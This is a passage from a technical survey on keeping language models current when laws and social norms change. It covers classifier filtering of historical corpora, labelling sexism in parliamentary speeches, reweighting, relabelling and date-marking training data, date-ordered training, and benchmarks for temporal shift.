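Because large models are slow, the last step is to train a small classifier on their labels and run it over the whole corpus. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained one called Celadon. It processed 100,000 passages in about five minutes, while the large model that supplied its labels took almost three and a half hours.

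Arnett and colleagues and Mendu and colleagues each tested their small classifier against labels from a large model, so the scores show how well the classifier copies that model, including its mistakes. Most of the false alarms from Mendu and colleagues' classifier were pages that only reported hateful statements or violence, which were also difficult for the large model to classify. Arnett and colleagues checked their large model against just 15 passages labelled by people, too few to estimate an error rate.

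### Two centuries of speeches in Parliament

The Parliament study applied most of this procedure to the kind of text a developer would need to label. Khursheed and colleagues began with 6.7 million speeches from 1803 to 2005 and used keywords to find 6,531 that might concern votes for women. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each one with up to five speeches on either side, and classified the speaker as for women's political rights, against them or mixed, or marked the speech as irrelevant. It marked 55% as irrelevant. In the rest, 74% of speakers were in favour, 19% against and 7% mixed.

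In a second pass, the model looked for sexism as defined by the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, a psychological scale from 1996. Hostile sexism degrades women or tries to control them. Benevolent sexism praises them as pure, gentle or fragile in ways that limit what they may do. A speech could contain both, and the model had to support each finding with an exact quotation.

It found sexism in 54% of the speeches against women's rights and 21% of those in favour. Opponents often combined the two forms, but 81% of the supporters' sexist speeches were purely benevolent. In 1867 Sir George Bowyer argued for women's right to vote but thought it "manifestly indecorous for them to attend the hustings", the public election meetings, and proposed that they use voting papers instead. In 1992 Ian Paisley welcomed a woman as Speaker of the House and praised women's "tenderness that some males do not have".

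Under the four labels, Bowyer criticised the norm that women should not vote but asserted the norm that they should keep away from rough public events. A speech that opposes one old norm may pass on another, so it needs a separate label for each norm in the register. Hostile sexism appeared in 60% of the sexist speeches from 1870 to 1899 but in less than a third of those after 1929, while benevolent sexism stayed at 74 to 83%. Tracking only hostile language would therefore make the old attitudes seem to have faded faster than they did.

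The model's labels for speakers' positions are fairly reliable, with a kappa of 0.71 against the final human labels, which the annotators had settled by discussion. But the model missed 30% of the speeches that people had marked as opposed, and it handled irony badly. In 1933, for example, Sir H. Croft remarked that the MP Nancy Astor would be content with "one vote for every woman". The model labelled this as support, though the annotators had read it as sarcasm.

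The labels for sexism are much less reliable. The annotators' initial kappa was 0.30 for hostile and 0.27 for benevolent sexism, although each had spent about 40 hours on the 300 speeches. When the model flagged a speech, it was right 77 to 86% of the time, but it found fewer than half of the speeches marked in the annotators' final labels, so it probably underestimates the share of speeches that contain sexism. In the human-labelled sample, 77% of opposing speeches and 38% of supporting ones contained sexism.

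A developer can correct a count for known errors with

true share ≈ flagged share × precision / recall

For supporters, a precision of about 0.8 and a recall of about 0.45 give 21% × 0.8 / 0.45 ≈ 37%, close to the human figure. For opponents, the same calculation gives 96%, far above the human figure of 77%, so the model's error rates must have differed between the two groups. The human sample included only 30 opposing speeches, but the gap is a reason to measure errors separately for each position and period.

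### What content filters do to historical text

Developers already run filters for harmful content on old documents, and these filters are a kind of attitude labeller. Arnett and colleagues examined how such filtering works on Common Corpus, a collection of out-of-copyright text that then came mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. A filter designed for the modern web gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and reacted to words such as "army" and "fear". Lists of banned words had similar problems. For example, "bitch" always referred to a female animal in one set of historical newspapers.

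Celadon, the team's replacement, scores each passage from 0 to 3 for violence and for bias based on race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. On the four bias scales, 0 means an objective mention, 1 an implied bias, 2 a clearly expressed bias and 3 the promotion of hatred or superiority. These levels resemble reporting, presupposing and asserting, but none is reserved for criticism. The large models used for labelling also gave high violence scores to almost any description of a violent event, so reports were again a source of error.

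Arnett and colleagues set lenient thresholds to avoid damaging the historical record. A passage passes if its five scores total 3 or less and none is above 2, and it counts as toxic only if the total reaches 7. They proposed content warnings for mild cases and rewriting for the worst. A filter designed to catch hatred leaves most politely expressed old norms in place. For example, a calm editorial arguing that wives belong at home would probably score 2 for gender and 0 for everything else, so it would pass.

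In the later *Common Corpus* paper, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) describe an expanded version with two trillion tokens. They filtered its public-domain texts with Celadon because, they say, many do not meet modern ethical standards. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which includes American books from before 1929 and centuries of court decisions, cleaned each source separately, with tools that included toxicity classifiers trained on modern online comments. Arnett and colleagues' tests suggest that such classifiers work poorly on old text.

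*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the errors, using modern web text. It tested four filters, including a classifier trained on the same comments. Two annotators weighed the harm of keeping each sentence against the harm of removing it, and would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, since the researchers chose many of the sentences because automated systems disagreed on them. Automated systems flagged one sentence that reported an old norm rather than asserting it, by describing how people in the early 1970s reacted to a Black woman who sang openly about sex.

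The filters also missed much explicit hate speech. On historical text, they could easily remove a passage in which a reformer quotes an insult and keep one in which an employer politely assumes that women will resign. The remaining text would then favour the old norm more than the unfiltered text did.

Researchers who study the past may want no filtering at all. *TimeCapsule* (2026) argues that a Victorian language model without its period's racial and imperial assumptions is useless for studying them. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a set of models trained on Polish text from before 1918, leaves antisemitic material in for the same reason but recommends a filter before any public interactive use. *Institutional Books* (2026) and *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026), which prepare scanned publications for training, warn users that the text may contain outdated or harmful language. A general assistant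 has a different purpose, so its developer can't simply copy these choices.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good labeller raises mostly false alarms when it is looking for something rare. Suppose that 2% of a million documents assert the old norm. That is a plausible share, since Mendu and colleagues classed 2.1 to 4.1% of pages in three web datasets as toxic. Suppose also that the labeller has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it correctly passes 95% of the other documents. Then

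correct flags = 20,000 × 0.90 = 18,000

false flags = 980,000 × 0.05 = 49,000

precision = 18,000 / 67,000 ≈ 27%

Deleting every flagged document would remove 49,000 sound documents along with the 18,000 that assert the norm. The losses would fall disproportionately on histories and reformers' pamphlets, which are the documents most easily mistaken for assertions of the norm.

Down-weighting a document does less harm than deleting it when the labeller has flagged it by mistake. If flagged documents keep a quarter of their weight, the documents that assert the old rule count for 2,000 + 18,000 / 4 = 6,500 instead of 20,000, and the sound documents flagged by mistake still count for 12,250. With deletion, the first group would count for 2,000 and the second for zero. At a precision of 27%, down-weighting is safer, although it leaves more of the old norm in the data.

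The developer can also improve the flags before acting on them. One option is to raise the threshold to flag only the highest-scoring documents. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) notes that the recommended cut-offs for one widely used toxicity scorer range from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. Another option is to have people or a stronger model check the 67,000 flagged documents, which is far less work than reading the full million. The table compares these options, using invented but reasonable error rates.

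| Procedure | Flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Asserting documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 67,000 | 18,000 | 27% | 2,000 |
| Higher threshold (recall 70%, specificity 99%) | 23,800 | 14,000 | 59% | 6,000 |
| Second pass with the same error rates | 18,650 | 16,200 | 87% | 3,800 |
| Second pass with specificity of 70% | 30,900 | 16,200 | 52% | 3,800 |

The 87% figure assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the first's. A document that misled one model may well mislead another, so the last row uses a lower specificity. A second pass by people, or by a model instructed to focus on quotation and criticism, is more likely to catch errors that the first check missed.

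Narrowing the search first also helps. About 9% of the speeches found by the keyword search in the Parliament study opposed women's rights. At that rate, a single pass with 90% recall and 95% specificity would have a precision of about 63%. But keywords miss some documents. The study's search missed a 1920 speech that mocked plans to let younger women vote by imagining babies going to the polls in prams, because "women" did not appear close enough to a voting term.

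Precision measured on a test set may not hold for the whole corpus. Up to a third of Mendu and colleagues' 491 test pages were toxic, a far higher share than on the web, so precision in a full crawl could be lower. To estimate it, the developer should have people read a few hundred randomly chosen flagged documents. Recall is harder to check. After the single pass in the example, only 2,000 of the 933,000 unflagged documents assert the norm, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two. Sampling mostly from documents that scored just below the threshold is more efficient, but the estimate must then be adjusted for the uneven sampling.

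## Reweighting, relabelling or date-marking the data

A developer who has flagged the documents that assert an old rule can deal with them in six main ways. The methods differ in how strongly they push the model towards the current answer and in what else the model loses.

| Choice | What the developer does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Removes the flagged documents | The model loses the old rule and everything else in those documents |
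| Down-weight | Samples them less often or shrinks their loss | A few newer documents carry most of the weight |
| Repeat newer material | Samples documents under the new rule more often | The model memorises them |
| Relabel | Replaces an old outcome with the one the new rule gives | The new outcome is wrong |
| Mark with dates | Adds the date of the law or norm to each document | Users ask questions without giving a date |
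| Train last on recent data | Puts the newest documents at the end of training | The model forgets older material that is still valid |

Developers can combine these. Date-marking keeps both rules in the data and shows the model when each applied.

### Choosing a weight

Training normally minimises the average loss over all documents. With weights, it minimises

L(θ) = Σ mᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) / Σ mᵢ

where θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓᵢ is the loss on document i, and mᵢ is that document's multiplier. A multiplier of 1 leaves the document as it was, and 0 deletes it. Sampling documents in proportion to mᵢ has the same effect on average and saves computation, because the model rarely processes documents that barely count. A multiplier on the loss allows more precision, since it can apply to one passage, such as a manager's letter from 1925 in a modern history of banking.

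Suppose that 900 documents assert an old rule and 100 assert its replacement. To give the old rule a share s of the total weight, the developer sets the multiplier for the old documents to

m = [s / (1 − s)] × (N_new / N_old)

For a share of 20%, this is 0.25 × 100 / 900, or about 0.028, so each old document counts one thirty-sixth as much as a new one. If the model's probabilities match the shares of weight, as in the simple case at the start, the probability of the current answer rises from 10% to 80%.

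Unequal weights also waste data. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted documents that would give an equally reliable average:

n_eff = (Σ mᵢ)² / Σ mᵢ²

The effective sample size here is (25 + 100)² / (900 × 0.028² + 100) ≈ 155. For estimating an average, the developer's 1,000 weighted documents are about as informative as 155 equally weighted ones. A language model does much more than take an average, so the figure is only a rough guide.

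| Old rule's share | Multiplier | Probability of the current answer | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (no change) | 1 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 0.111 | 50% | 360 |
| 20% | 0.028 | 80% | 155 |
| 5% | 0.006 | 95% | 111 |
| 0% (deletion) | 0 | 100% | 100 |

Losing this much text from a corpus of trillions of tokens won't affect the model's English, but it could affect the model's knowledge of anything covered only in these documents, such as how a local housing tribunal works.

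The developer could instead keep the old documents at full weight and repeat each new one 36 times. The shares and the effective sample would be the same, because both depend only on the ratio between the weights. But the model would train on 4,500 documents, 3,600 of them copies of the same 100, and would probably memorise the wording of those 100. The Olmo 3 developers repeated even their best web pages at most seven times. With that limit, keeping the same shares would require a multiplier of 7/36, or about 0.19, for the old documents, so the model would train on 700 copies of new documents and about 175 old ones.

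A very low multiplier treats wrongly flagged documents almost as harshly as deletion does. In the earlier example, where only 27% of flags were correct, a multiplier of 0.028 would nearly erase 49,000 sound documents. One precaution is to scale the reduction by pᵢ, the estimated probability that document i really asserts the old rule:

mᵢ = 1 − pᵢ(1 − m)

A document with a probability of 27% then keeps 74% of its weight, and one at 95% keeps about 8%. But the old rule would also keep more than its intended share, so the developer should improve the flags before relying on this formula.

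### What deletion loses

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* measured the effect of deleting web documents that a toxicity classifier had scored highly. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the remaining text. The strictest filter kept 61% of the data, and average performance on question-answering tasks fell by 2.7%. The filtered models produced less toxic text but were worse at recognising it.

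Deleting text that expresses old norms could have a similar effect. A model never trained on an argument for firing married women may fail to recognise one in a user's message or to explain why employers once found it persuasive. This is an inference from the findings on toxicity, as the study did not test outdated norms.

The size of the loss also depends on the source. When the researchers removed all the books, about 7% of the text, from a second dataset, average question-answering performance fell by 2.7%. Removing the legal text, about 9% of the dataset, lowered performance by only 0.6%. The questions covered general subjects, so the second figure is weak evidence about legal knowledge.

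Deleting repealed law causes a more direct problem, because a model trained without it can't help with disputes about events before the repeal unless someone supplies the old text. Deletion is easiest to justify for exact copies of an obsolete page when a dated copy remains in the corpus.

### Giving old cases new answers

Relabelling keeps the facts of an old case and changes the outcome. In the Thai lump-sum case, "no" under the 1999 text would become "yes" under the 2015 text. A developer would take four steps:

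1. Use the register to find cases that depend on a changed rule.
2. Set aside amendments that changed only the wording, because the old answer still holds.
3. Apply the current text to the recorded facts and write the new outcome.
4. Mark the result as a hypothetical case under current law, so that the model doesn't learn that the court ruled this way in 2014.

In the example with 900 old documents, suppose relabelling produces the correct current answer 90% of the time and leaves the old answer in the rest. The old rule's share drops to 90 in 1,000, or 9%, and every document still counts in full. Both results are better than with a multiplier of 0.028. The old rule's share stays below 20% as long as relabelling fails in fewer than about 22% of the old documents.

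The method works only if the file contains the facts the new rule depends on. A court that applied the 1999 text had no reason to record whether a grandparent was alive, because grandparents could not inherit the money, but that fact matters under the 2015 text. Similarly, German tenancy files from before 2025 may record only that a tenant's objection lacked a signature, not whether it arrived by email.

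Loan files are even harder to relabel. A married woman whom a bank refused in 1970 might also have been refused under current rules, which bar lenders from considering her sex or marital status. The developer would have to estimate what a fair lender would have decided from her income and debts, and the bank may never have recorded her income separately from her husband's. Some women may not have applied because they expected a refusal, and relabelling can't recover their missing applications.

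Developers have even less guidance for social norms, because no text determines the new answer. A developer could replace the reply in an old advice column, but the replacement would be the developer's own opinion or another model's, which strengthens the objection about locking in present values. Keeping the original with its date and adding a separate modern reply to the same letter preserves more evidence of how opinion changed.

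The rewriting experiment in *The Future of Facts* showed that changing the answers doesn't guarantee that a model will reject the old ones. Relabelled cases may therefore need to state both the new outcome and that the old one no longer applies.

### Why age is a poor substitute

Age is the easiest basis for a weight, because it needs no register and no labels. The usual formula is exponential decay. For a document t years old,

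m(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h)

where λ is the rate of decay and h is the half-life, the time in which a document loses half its weight.

If a document's weight halves every ten years, a fifty-year-old textbook on contract law that is still correct keeps 3% of its weight. A two-year-old guide that cites an act repealed last year keeps 87%, so the guide counts about 28 times as much as the textbook. A shorter half-life doesn't fix this. At one year, the guide still keeps 25%, and the textbook keeps practically nothing.

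Reversals make the problem worse. In the US abortion law example, the 1965 treatise is closer to current law than the 2015 textbook, but in 2026 the treatise would keep 1.5% of its weight and the textbook would keep 47%.

Jain and Shenoy (2024), in *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning*, tried to make decay less crude by letting each example fade at its own rate. They built up their method, MuScaTeL, in stages:

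1. Start with one exponential curve for all examples, and tune its rate on data from just after the training period.
2. Replace it with a weighted sum of curves, Σ zₖ e^(−λₖt), in which some curves fade quickly and others slowly.
3. Let a small neural network, the scorer, read each example x and choose the mixture. The weight becomes m(x, t) = Σ gₖ(x) e^(−λₖt).
4. Train the scorer and the main model together. The main model minimises its weighted loss on the training data, while the scorer learns to choose weights that make the main model do better on the later data.

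The scorer could halve a news story's weight every two years and a statute's every hundred years, so the statute would keep 71% of its weight after fifty years.

The largest test used 39 million photographs taken between 2004 and 2014, and the task was to identify which of 712 regions each one came from. With equal weights, accuracy was 45.9% in the first year after the training and tuning periods and 41.0% in the fifth. With MuScaTeL it was 49.1% and 47.2%, so the advantage grew from 3.2 to 6.2 percentage points as the models aged. Each stage of the method improved on the one before. MuScaTeL also raised accuracy in classifying later news headlines from 70.4% to 73.1%. Each pass through the data took 1.2 to 1.5 times as long as in ordinary training.

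These were mostly classification tasks, and Jain and Shenoy did not pretrain a language model. Their scorer also favoured objects that looked modern. A version trained without each example's age still gave older photos somewhat less weight. A legal scorer could likewise favour modern-looking text, including a recent guide that cites a repealed act.

Tuning the scorer on questions with verified answers under current law could prevent that, because the scorer might learn to penalise citations of the repealed act, whatever the document's age. It would then be estimating something close to the regime. Finding repealed statutes this way would take more work than checking a register, which already lists them, but the method could be useful for norms.

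*ToReMi* (2025) adjusts data weights by topic during pretraining. However, topic doesn't distinguish support for a superseded rule from opposition to it. A pamphlet defending the dismissal of married teachers would receive the same adjustment as one attacking it.

### What happens when developers favour recent text

Thomas and colleagues compared two ways of choosing pretraining data from FineWeb, a large web dataset. For each cutoff year, they trained one 411-million-parameter model on all the data up to that year and another on only the last five years. They repeated the comparison with five training recipes and measured perplexity on text from the year after the cutoff.

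The five-year window usually did better on web pages and on PubMed, a database of biomedical research. On arXiv, a collection of scientific papers, neither choice was clearly better. Thomas and colleagues therefore advise developers to sample older text less often but not discard it.

They also tested how a developer could choose between the two datasets. The model that did better on the target field's most recent available year also did better on the next year in 97% of cases. With test data five years old, the choice was right only 51% of the time for web pages, about the same as chance. For PubMed and arXiv, older test data remained useful.

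In a second experiment, each trained model received a little extra training on 1.6 million tokens from a single year. Text from the current year always worked better than text from five years earlier. The most recent year was always the best choice for PubMed, but for arXiv it was best in only 12 of 18 comparisons. On arXiv, choosing the year by its results on current text removed 87% of the average loss from a poor choice.

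The third experiment, on labels, is closest to the situation of a developer with a budget for expert annotation. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to identify the underlying weakness in descriptions of software vulnerabilities. They trained one version on examples spread over all earlier years and another on the same number of examples from the latest year alone. Using recent examples raised accuracy in the following year by 2.63 percentage points on average, and helped in all 20 combinations of year and budget.

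These results support favouring recent text in general, but they are weak evidence about superseded rules. Perplexity improves when a model knows new names, topics and phrases. A model could predict next year's web pages better and still give the old notice period for a tenancy, because that error involves only a few tokens. The vulnerability task has correct answers, but the experiment did not separate changes in how experts classify the same flaw from changes in which flaws appear.

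*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* tested in 2023 whether developers can leave the pretraining data alone and correct the model afterwards. The researchers trained four models on web text, each with a different cutoff year (2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022). They then fine-tuned each model on labelled data from particular years and evaluated it on data from every year, using five tasks drawn from news, Twitter and science.

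Each year of mismatch between the fine-tuning data and the test lowered performance by 2.8 points on average. Each year between the pretraining data and the test lowered it by 0.4 points, even when the fine-tuning data came from the same period as the test. This pretraining effect was stronger in the models with 1.5 billion parameters than in much smaller ones, where it averaged less than 0.1 points. Newer models were not always better, since the 2022 model did worse than earlier ones on tests from the Obama years.

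Fine-tuning on current cases should therefore help more than the same shift in pretraining dates, but the older text should still have some influence. The tests measured performance on general language tasks, so they can't show how much of that influence consists of old rules.

### Training in date order

Training on documents in date order is another way to favour recent text without removing anything. Most developers shuffle their data, so text from 2018 and 2024 is mixed throughout training. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model with 6 billion parameters on Common Crawl releases in order from 2018 to 2025. They used about 315 billion tokens for each year, 2.5 trillion in all.

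The comparison model had the same design and trained on the same number of tokens in shuffled order. On general benchmarks, the date-ordered model scored lower for much of training but caught up by the end. The team also wrote questions about 7,167 facts that change over time, such as who coached a basketball team in a given year. The date-ordered model answered questions about recent years more accurately and matched facts to years more precisely.

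The shuffled model did best on older facts, possibly because the web had repeated them more often. Its relative performance on facts from different years barely changed during training, so more of the same shuffled data would probably not have made it more current.

The shuffled data covered only 2020 to 2024, while the date-ordered model was also trained on pages from 2025. Fabre and colleagues scored both models on facts up to 2024, but those pages still mention who held a post the year before, so they may explain some of the date-ordered model's advantage on 2024. Most of the questions concern sport and awards, where each change produces many new articles, whereas an amendment to one section of a housing act may produce very few.

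Training in date order may also make a model easier to correct later. In *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), a model with 110 million parameters trained in date order needed 53 update steps before a replacement answer ranked first, against 89 for a model trained on shuffled data. It needed 38 steps to learn a new fact, against 57. Needing fewer steps would be useful to someone who updates a model after each legislative session.

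Date-ordered training may also have a disadvantage, according to the same study. At any point in training, nearly all the documents come from the same period, so the year does little to help the model predict the text. The year is more informative in shuffled data, where old and new answers appear together. Shuffled training therefore rewards the model more for learning which rule belongs to which date, at least if the documents state their dates. Fabre and colleagues' date-ordered model was nevertheless more precise, which suggests that this disadvantage need not be decisive.

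In *ChronosLex*, Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) ran the closest test on legal documents, training classifiers on six tasks, one period at a time. Four tasks involved assigning topics to British or European Union legislation. The other two involved predicting which articles of the Convention applicants had invoked and which the court found violated, using about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

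Training in date order improved predictions for later documents on three of the six tasks. On others, the models fitted the latest period too closely and lost useful knowledge from earlier ones. Standard remedies for this forgetting helped. One mixes a stored sample of older documents into each new stage of training, and another penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier periods.

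Methods that looked for patterns holding in every period did poorly, and they have no stable pattern to find if the correct answer has changed. Santosh and colleagues' remedies for forgetting may bring back superseded rules when they use a stored sample of old judgments. A developer who replays old text, as work on TiC-LM also recommends for some fields, should use the register to choose the sample and leave out undated documents that assert superseded rules.

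These studies weight or order documents by age, topic or usefulness for predicting later data, and none does so by legal or social regime. The closest case is the Alice assistant's base model. Its developers excluded acts no longer in force, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero, but did not measure the effect of doing so separately. The case for regime-based weights therefore rests on the arithmetic above and on indirect evidence.

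### Keeping each rule under its own date

Date-marking lets a model learn a separate answer for each period, so it doesn't have to choose between old and new. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) proposed the basic technique, which is to train the model on each text together with its timestamp. Models trained this way memorized more facts from the training period, and their confidence in predictions about later periods matched their accuracy more closely. The researchers could also update the models with new data without retraining them from scratch.

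The date marker has to show when the rule in a document applied. A judgment should carry the date of the law it applied, and an advice column the date it was written. If the developer knows only a range of dates, the marker can give that range. Using the download date would teach the model to associate old rules with recent years.

A document that spans several training windows needs a date marker in each one to keep the rule and its date together. Repeating a ten-token marker in every 4,096-token window would take up only about 0.2% of the training text.

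A developer can also train the model directly to switch answers at the date of the change. *Engram Injection* (2026) does this for changed facts, such as a person's favourite colour going from blue to green. For a question q with the date τ, it compares the two answers:

M(τ) = log p(new | q, τ) − log p(old | q, τ)

A positive value means that the model favours the new answer. If it gives "green" a probability of 70% and "blue" 20%, M is log 3.5, or about 1.25. Training asks for M to be at least μ after the change and at most −μ before it. One loss with this effect is

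max(0, μ − M(after)) + max(0, μ + M(before))

The loss is zero only if the model scores the right answer above the wrong one by a sufficient margin both before and after the date. In the Thai case, the old answer would be "no", the new one "yes", and the boundary would be the day the amendment took effect. Transitional rules would need their own examples.

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) report the strongest results on dated facts in *Style-Debiased DPO*. They used AToKE, a benchmark of facts that change over time, with 8,819 cases. Each case had an old answer, a new answer and the period when each was correct. For every case, they wrote sentences stating both facts with their dates, paraphrased each sentence ten times, and generated questions from the results. They trained Llama 3.1 8B first on this text, then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

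| Stage | New facts | Old facts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.025 | 0.147 | 0.086 |
| After training on dated text | 0.892 | 0.878 | 0.885 |
| Dated text, then standard DPO | 0.620 | 0.855 | 0.738 |
| Dated text, then style-debiased DPO | 0.987 | 0.976 | 0.982 |

Scores are the share of questions answered correctly. For questions about old facts, the correct answer is the one that held in the earlier period. The dated text alone produced most of the improvement, and standard DPO then undid some of it. The rejected answers were the model's own, and 85% of them were factually right and differed from the preferred answers only in style. DPO made the model less likely to give those answers, and so less likely to give the correct facts in them.

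Yamamoto and Kawahara's version uses another language model to find the pairs that differ only in style, and reverses the preference in them. If p is the share of pairs with a real factual difference, each reversed pair receives the weight

p / (1 − p) = 0.148 / 0.852 ≈ 0.17

At the start of training, the factual pairs then push the model towards one style and the reversed pairs push it away from that style, so these effects cancel and only the factual difference remains. The same contrast with standard DPO appeared in two other models.

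Methods that edit a fact directly in a model's parameters were far worse at preserving old facts. Yamamoto and Kawahara cite results in which two such methods learned most of the new facts but answered only about 2% of the questions about old ones. Those tests used an older model and a different procedure, but the gap is too large to dismiss. In law, overwriting an old rule would leave the model unable to handle disputes that still depend on it.

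Legal rules will be harder than AToKE's facts. A model can answer "who was the minister in 2014?" with a name, but to answer a question about inheritance, it must apply the right version of a rule to the facts of a case. The training also used about 44 preference pairs per fact, built from statements with known dates, which a national statute book could supply. Social norms change at less precise dates, so examples should come from well before and well after the disputed years around each change.

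### When a question has no date

Most people who ask about their rights mean their rights today, but don't mention the year. A model trained on date-marked text then has to rely on its own estimate of the current year. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found that models have two such estimates, which can differ.

Researchers can estimate the year a model treats as the present by asking it directly or by checking which verb tenses it predicts. After the words "In 1960 there", a model is likely to continue with "was", and after the same words with a year far in the future, with "will". The year at which the more likely verb changes from past tense to present or future is the model's implied present. Across 13 models without post-training, this implied year was within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average.

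Developers commonly put the current date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small Olmo 2 model to read the date there, then tried 351 different years. The model stated the requested year 94.6% of the time, but its verbs matched that year only 1.7% of the time. The team also tested nine models from two other families. Seven matched the requested year more often when stating it than in their verbs, and the other two did the reverse. The best of the nine, with 27 billion parameters, always stated the right year, and its verbs matched that year 53% of the time.

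Fine-tuning did little better. The team moved every year in the training examples by a fixed amount, creating eight models with target years from 1988 to 2223. All eight stated a year within one year of their target, but the year implied by their verbs matched the target exactly in only one model, whose target was 2029. For targets of 1988, 2005 and 2008, the verbs still implied that the present was 2020. Editing the parameters could change either the stated year or the implied one, but no single edit changed both.

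Pretraining data did move the implied year. Olmo 2's pretraining ends with a smaller, carefully selected collection whose wording implied a later present than the first stage's. During this final stage, the implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. This somewhat supports training on recent text last, and suggests that the end of pretraining is a better place to set the model's default than the system prompt.

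Van Adrichem and colleagues studied verb tense rather than law, and did not test which idea of the present determines a model's choice between two versions of a rule. A model could state today's date correctly and still apply the law that dominated its pretraining data. A developer who marks documents with dates should therefore also include undated questions in post-training, answered under current law, and hold some out to test both with and without a date.

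## What temporal shift benchmarks measure

A developer who has reweighted or date-marked a corpus needs to check whether the model now gives current answers. Several benchmarks cover a broader problem, temporal shift, which is any difference between training data and later data caused by the passage of time. They measure how quickly models go out of date in general, but provide much less information about repealed rules and abandoned norms, because few of their test items depend on either.

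### How researchers build a temporal benchmark

A temporal benchmark needs dated documents or questions, training and test data from different periods, and a score for each length of time between them. It also needs a point of comparison, because a model trained on text up to 2017 may do badly on text from 2019 only because the later text is harder.

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) compares two language models trained on equal amounts of text. One model's text stopped in September 2017, while the other's included documents from 2018 and 2019. Both predicted the same 24,000 documents from those two years. The model with older data had 6% higher perplexity on one news collection, 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection. The gap widened as the test documents became more recent. A larger model's performance declined in the same way,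 and a model with newer data could beat one 60% larger with older data.

Performance worsened fastest on proper nouns and numbers. The older model was also poor at predicting words tied to social change, such as "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter". These errors are some evidence of changing norms, but a model can learn to predict "MeToo" without any change in the text it generates about harassment.

Later in 2021, the focus moved from predicting words to performing tasks. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on eight tasks, keeping each test period fixed while they varied the period of the training data. If S(t′→t) is the score of a model trained on period t′ and tested on period t, they calculate

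D(t′→t) = −[S(t′→t) − S(t→t)] × sign(t′ − t)

The sign term makes losses negative for training data older than the test data and positive for newer data, so both lie along one rising line. The slope of that line is the temporal degradation score, the average number of points lost per period of mismatch. The score was 7.7 for identifying the party of the US politician who wrote a tweet, 5.5 for identifying a news article's publisher, and 0.3 for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review. Over five years, the loss ranged from 1 point for reviews to 40 for politicians' tweets.

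Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. Because the mix of cases was so different, the 40 points don't show that 40% of the answers changed. Luu and colleagues distinguish changes in language from changes in the correct output for a given text, which correspond roughly to the input changes and answer changes defined earlier. They consider the two hard to separate and did not try to, so their score can't isolate the answer changes.

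*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) widened the range to six tasks, including some with images and hospital records, and offered two kinds of evaluation. The fixed evaluation trains a model on all data from before one date and reports its average and worst results for later periods. The streaming evaluation updates the model period by period and tests it each time on the next few periods, which is closer to how developers maintain a product. The table gives fixed evaluation results for the five tasks scored by accuracy.

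| Task | Training years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Student's gender, from a yearbook portrait | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use, from a satellite image | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Category of a scientific paper, from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% |

Yao and colleagues tried 13 training methods, and none was consistently better than ordinary training.

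Their choice of data limits how far the results apply to law. They looked for datasets in which performance falls gradually, and left out one on how strongly drugs bind to proteins because performance dropped suddenly in 2017. A statute usually changes on a single day, so the same criterion would exclude many amendments.

The yearbook task comes closest to testing changes in social norms, which Yao and colleagues list among the things that changed in the photographs. The training portraits date from 1930 to 1969 and the test portraits from 1970 onwards. A model that learned to associate long hair with girls will presumably misclassify some boys from the 1970s. That error comes from an old custom, but the task only tests whether a model can identify a student's gender. A model could do that perfectly and still advise boys to keep their hair short.

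### Replaying old crawls

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) brought this work closer to the scale of modern pretraining. It simulates a developer who receives one web crawl a month and keeps updating the same model. The dataset has 114 monthly crawls, from May 2013 to July 2024, with 2.9 trillion tokens available for training. The main experiments trained models with 3 billion parameters on up to 440 billion tokens. The team removed duplicates only within each month, partly because comparing across months might discard an updated page on which only a few key facts had changed.

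The researchers compared three kinds of training method. The first kind adjusted the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model. The other two were the remedies for forgetting described earlier, a penalty on large changes to the model and replay of older text. With replay, a share α of the training tokens in month t comes from the new crawl, and the rest is split equally among the t − 1 earlier crawls. The researchers tried α = 1/2 and α = 1/t, the second of which gives every crawl an equal share. By the last month, α = 1/t leaves less than 1% of the tokens for the new crawl.

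Without replay, the models forgot much of the older web text. The best compromise combined α = 1/2 with a learning rate that fell over the whole run. On almost every measure of web text, it matched or beat a series of seven models retrained from scratch about every two years, and it used 38% as many tokens.

However, replay had mixed effects on specialised text. The table shows the logarithm of each model's perplexity minus that of a model trained on all the months together. Lower is better, and 0.1 means a perplexity about 10% higher. Except in the second row, the test text comes from about the same time as the model's latest crawl.

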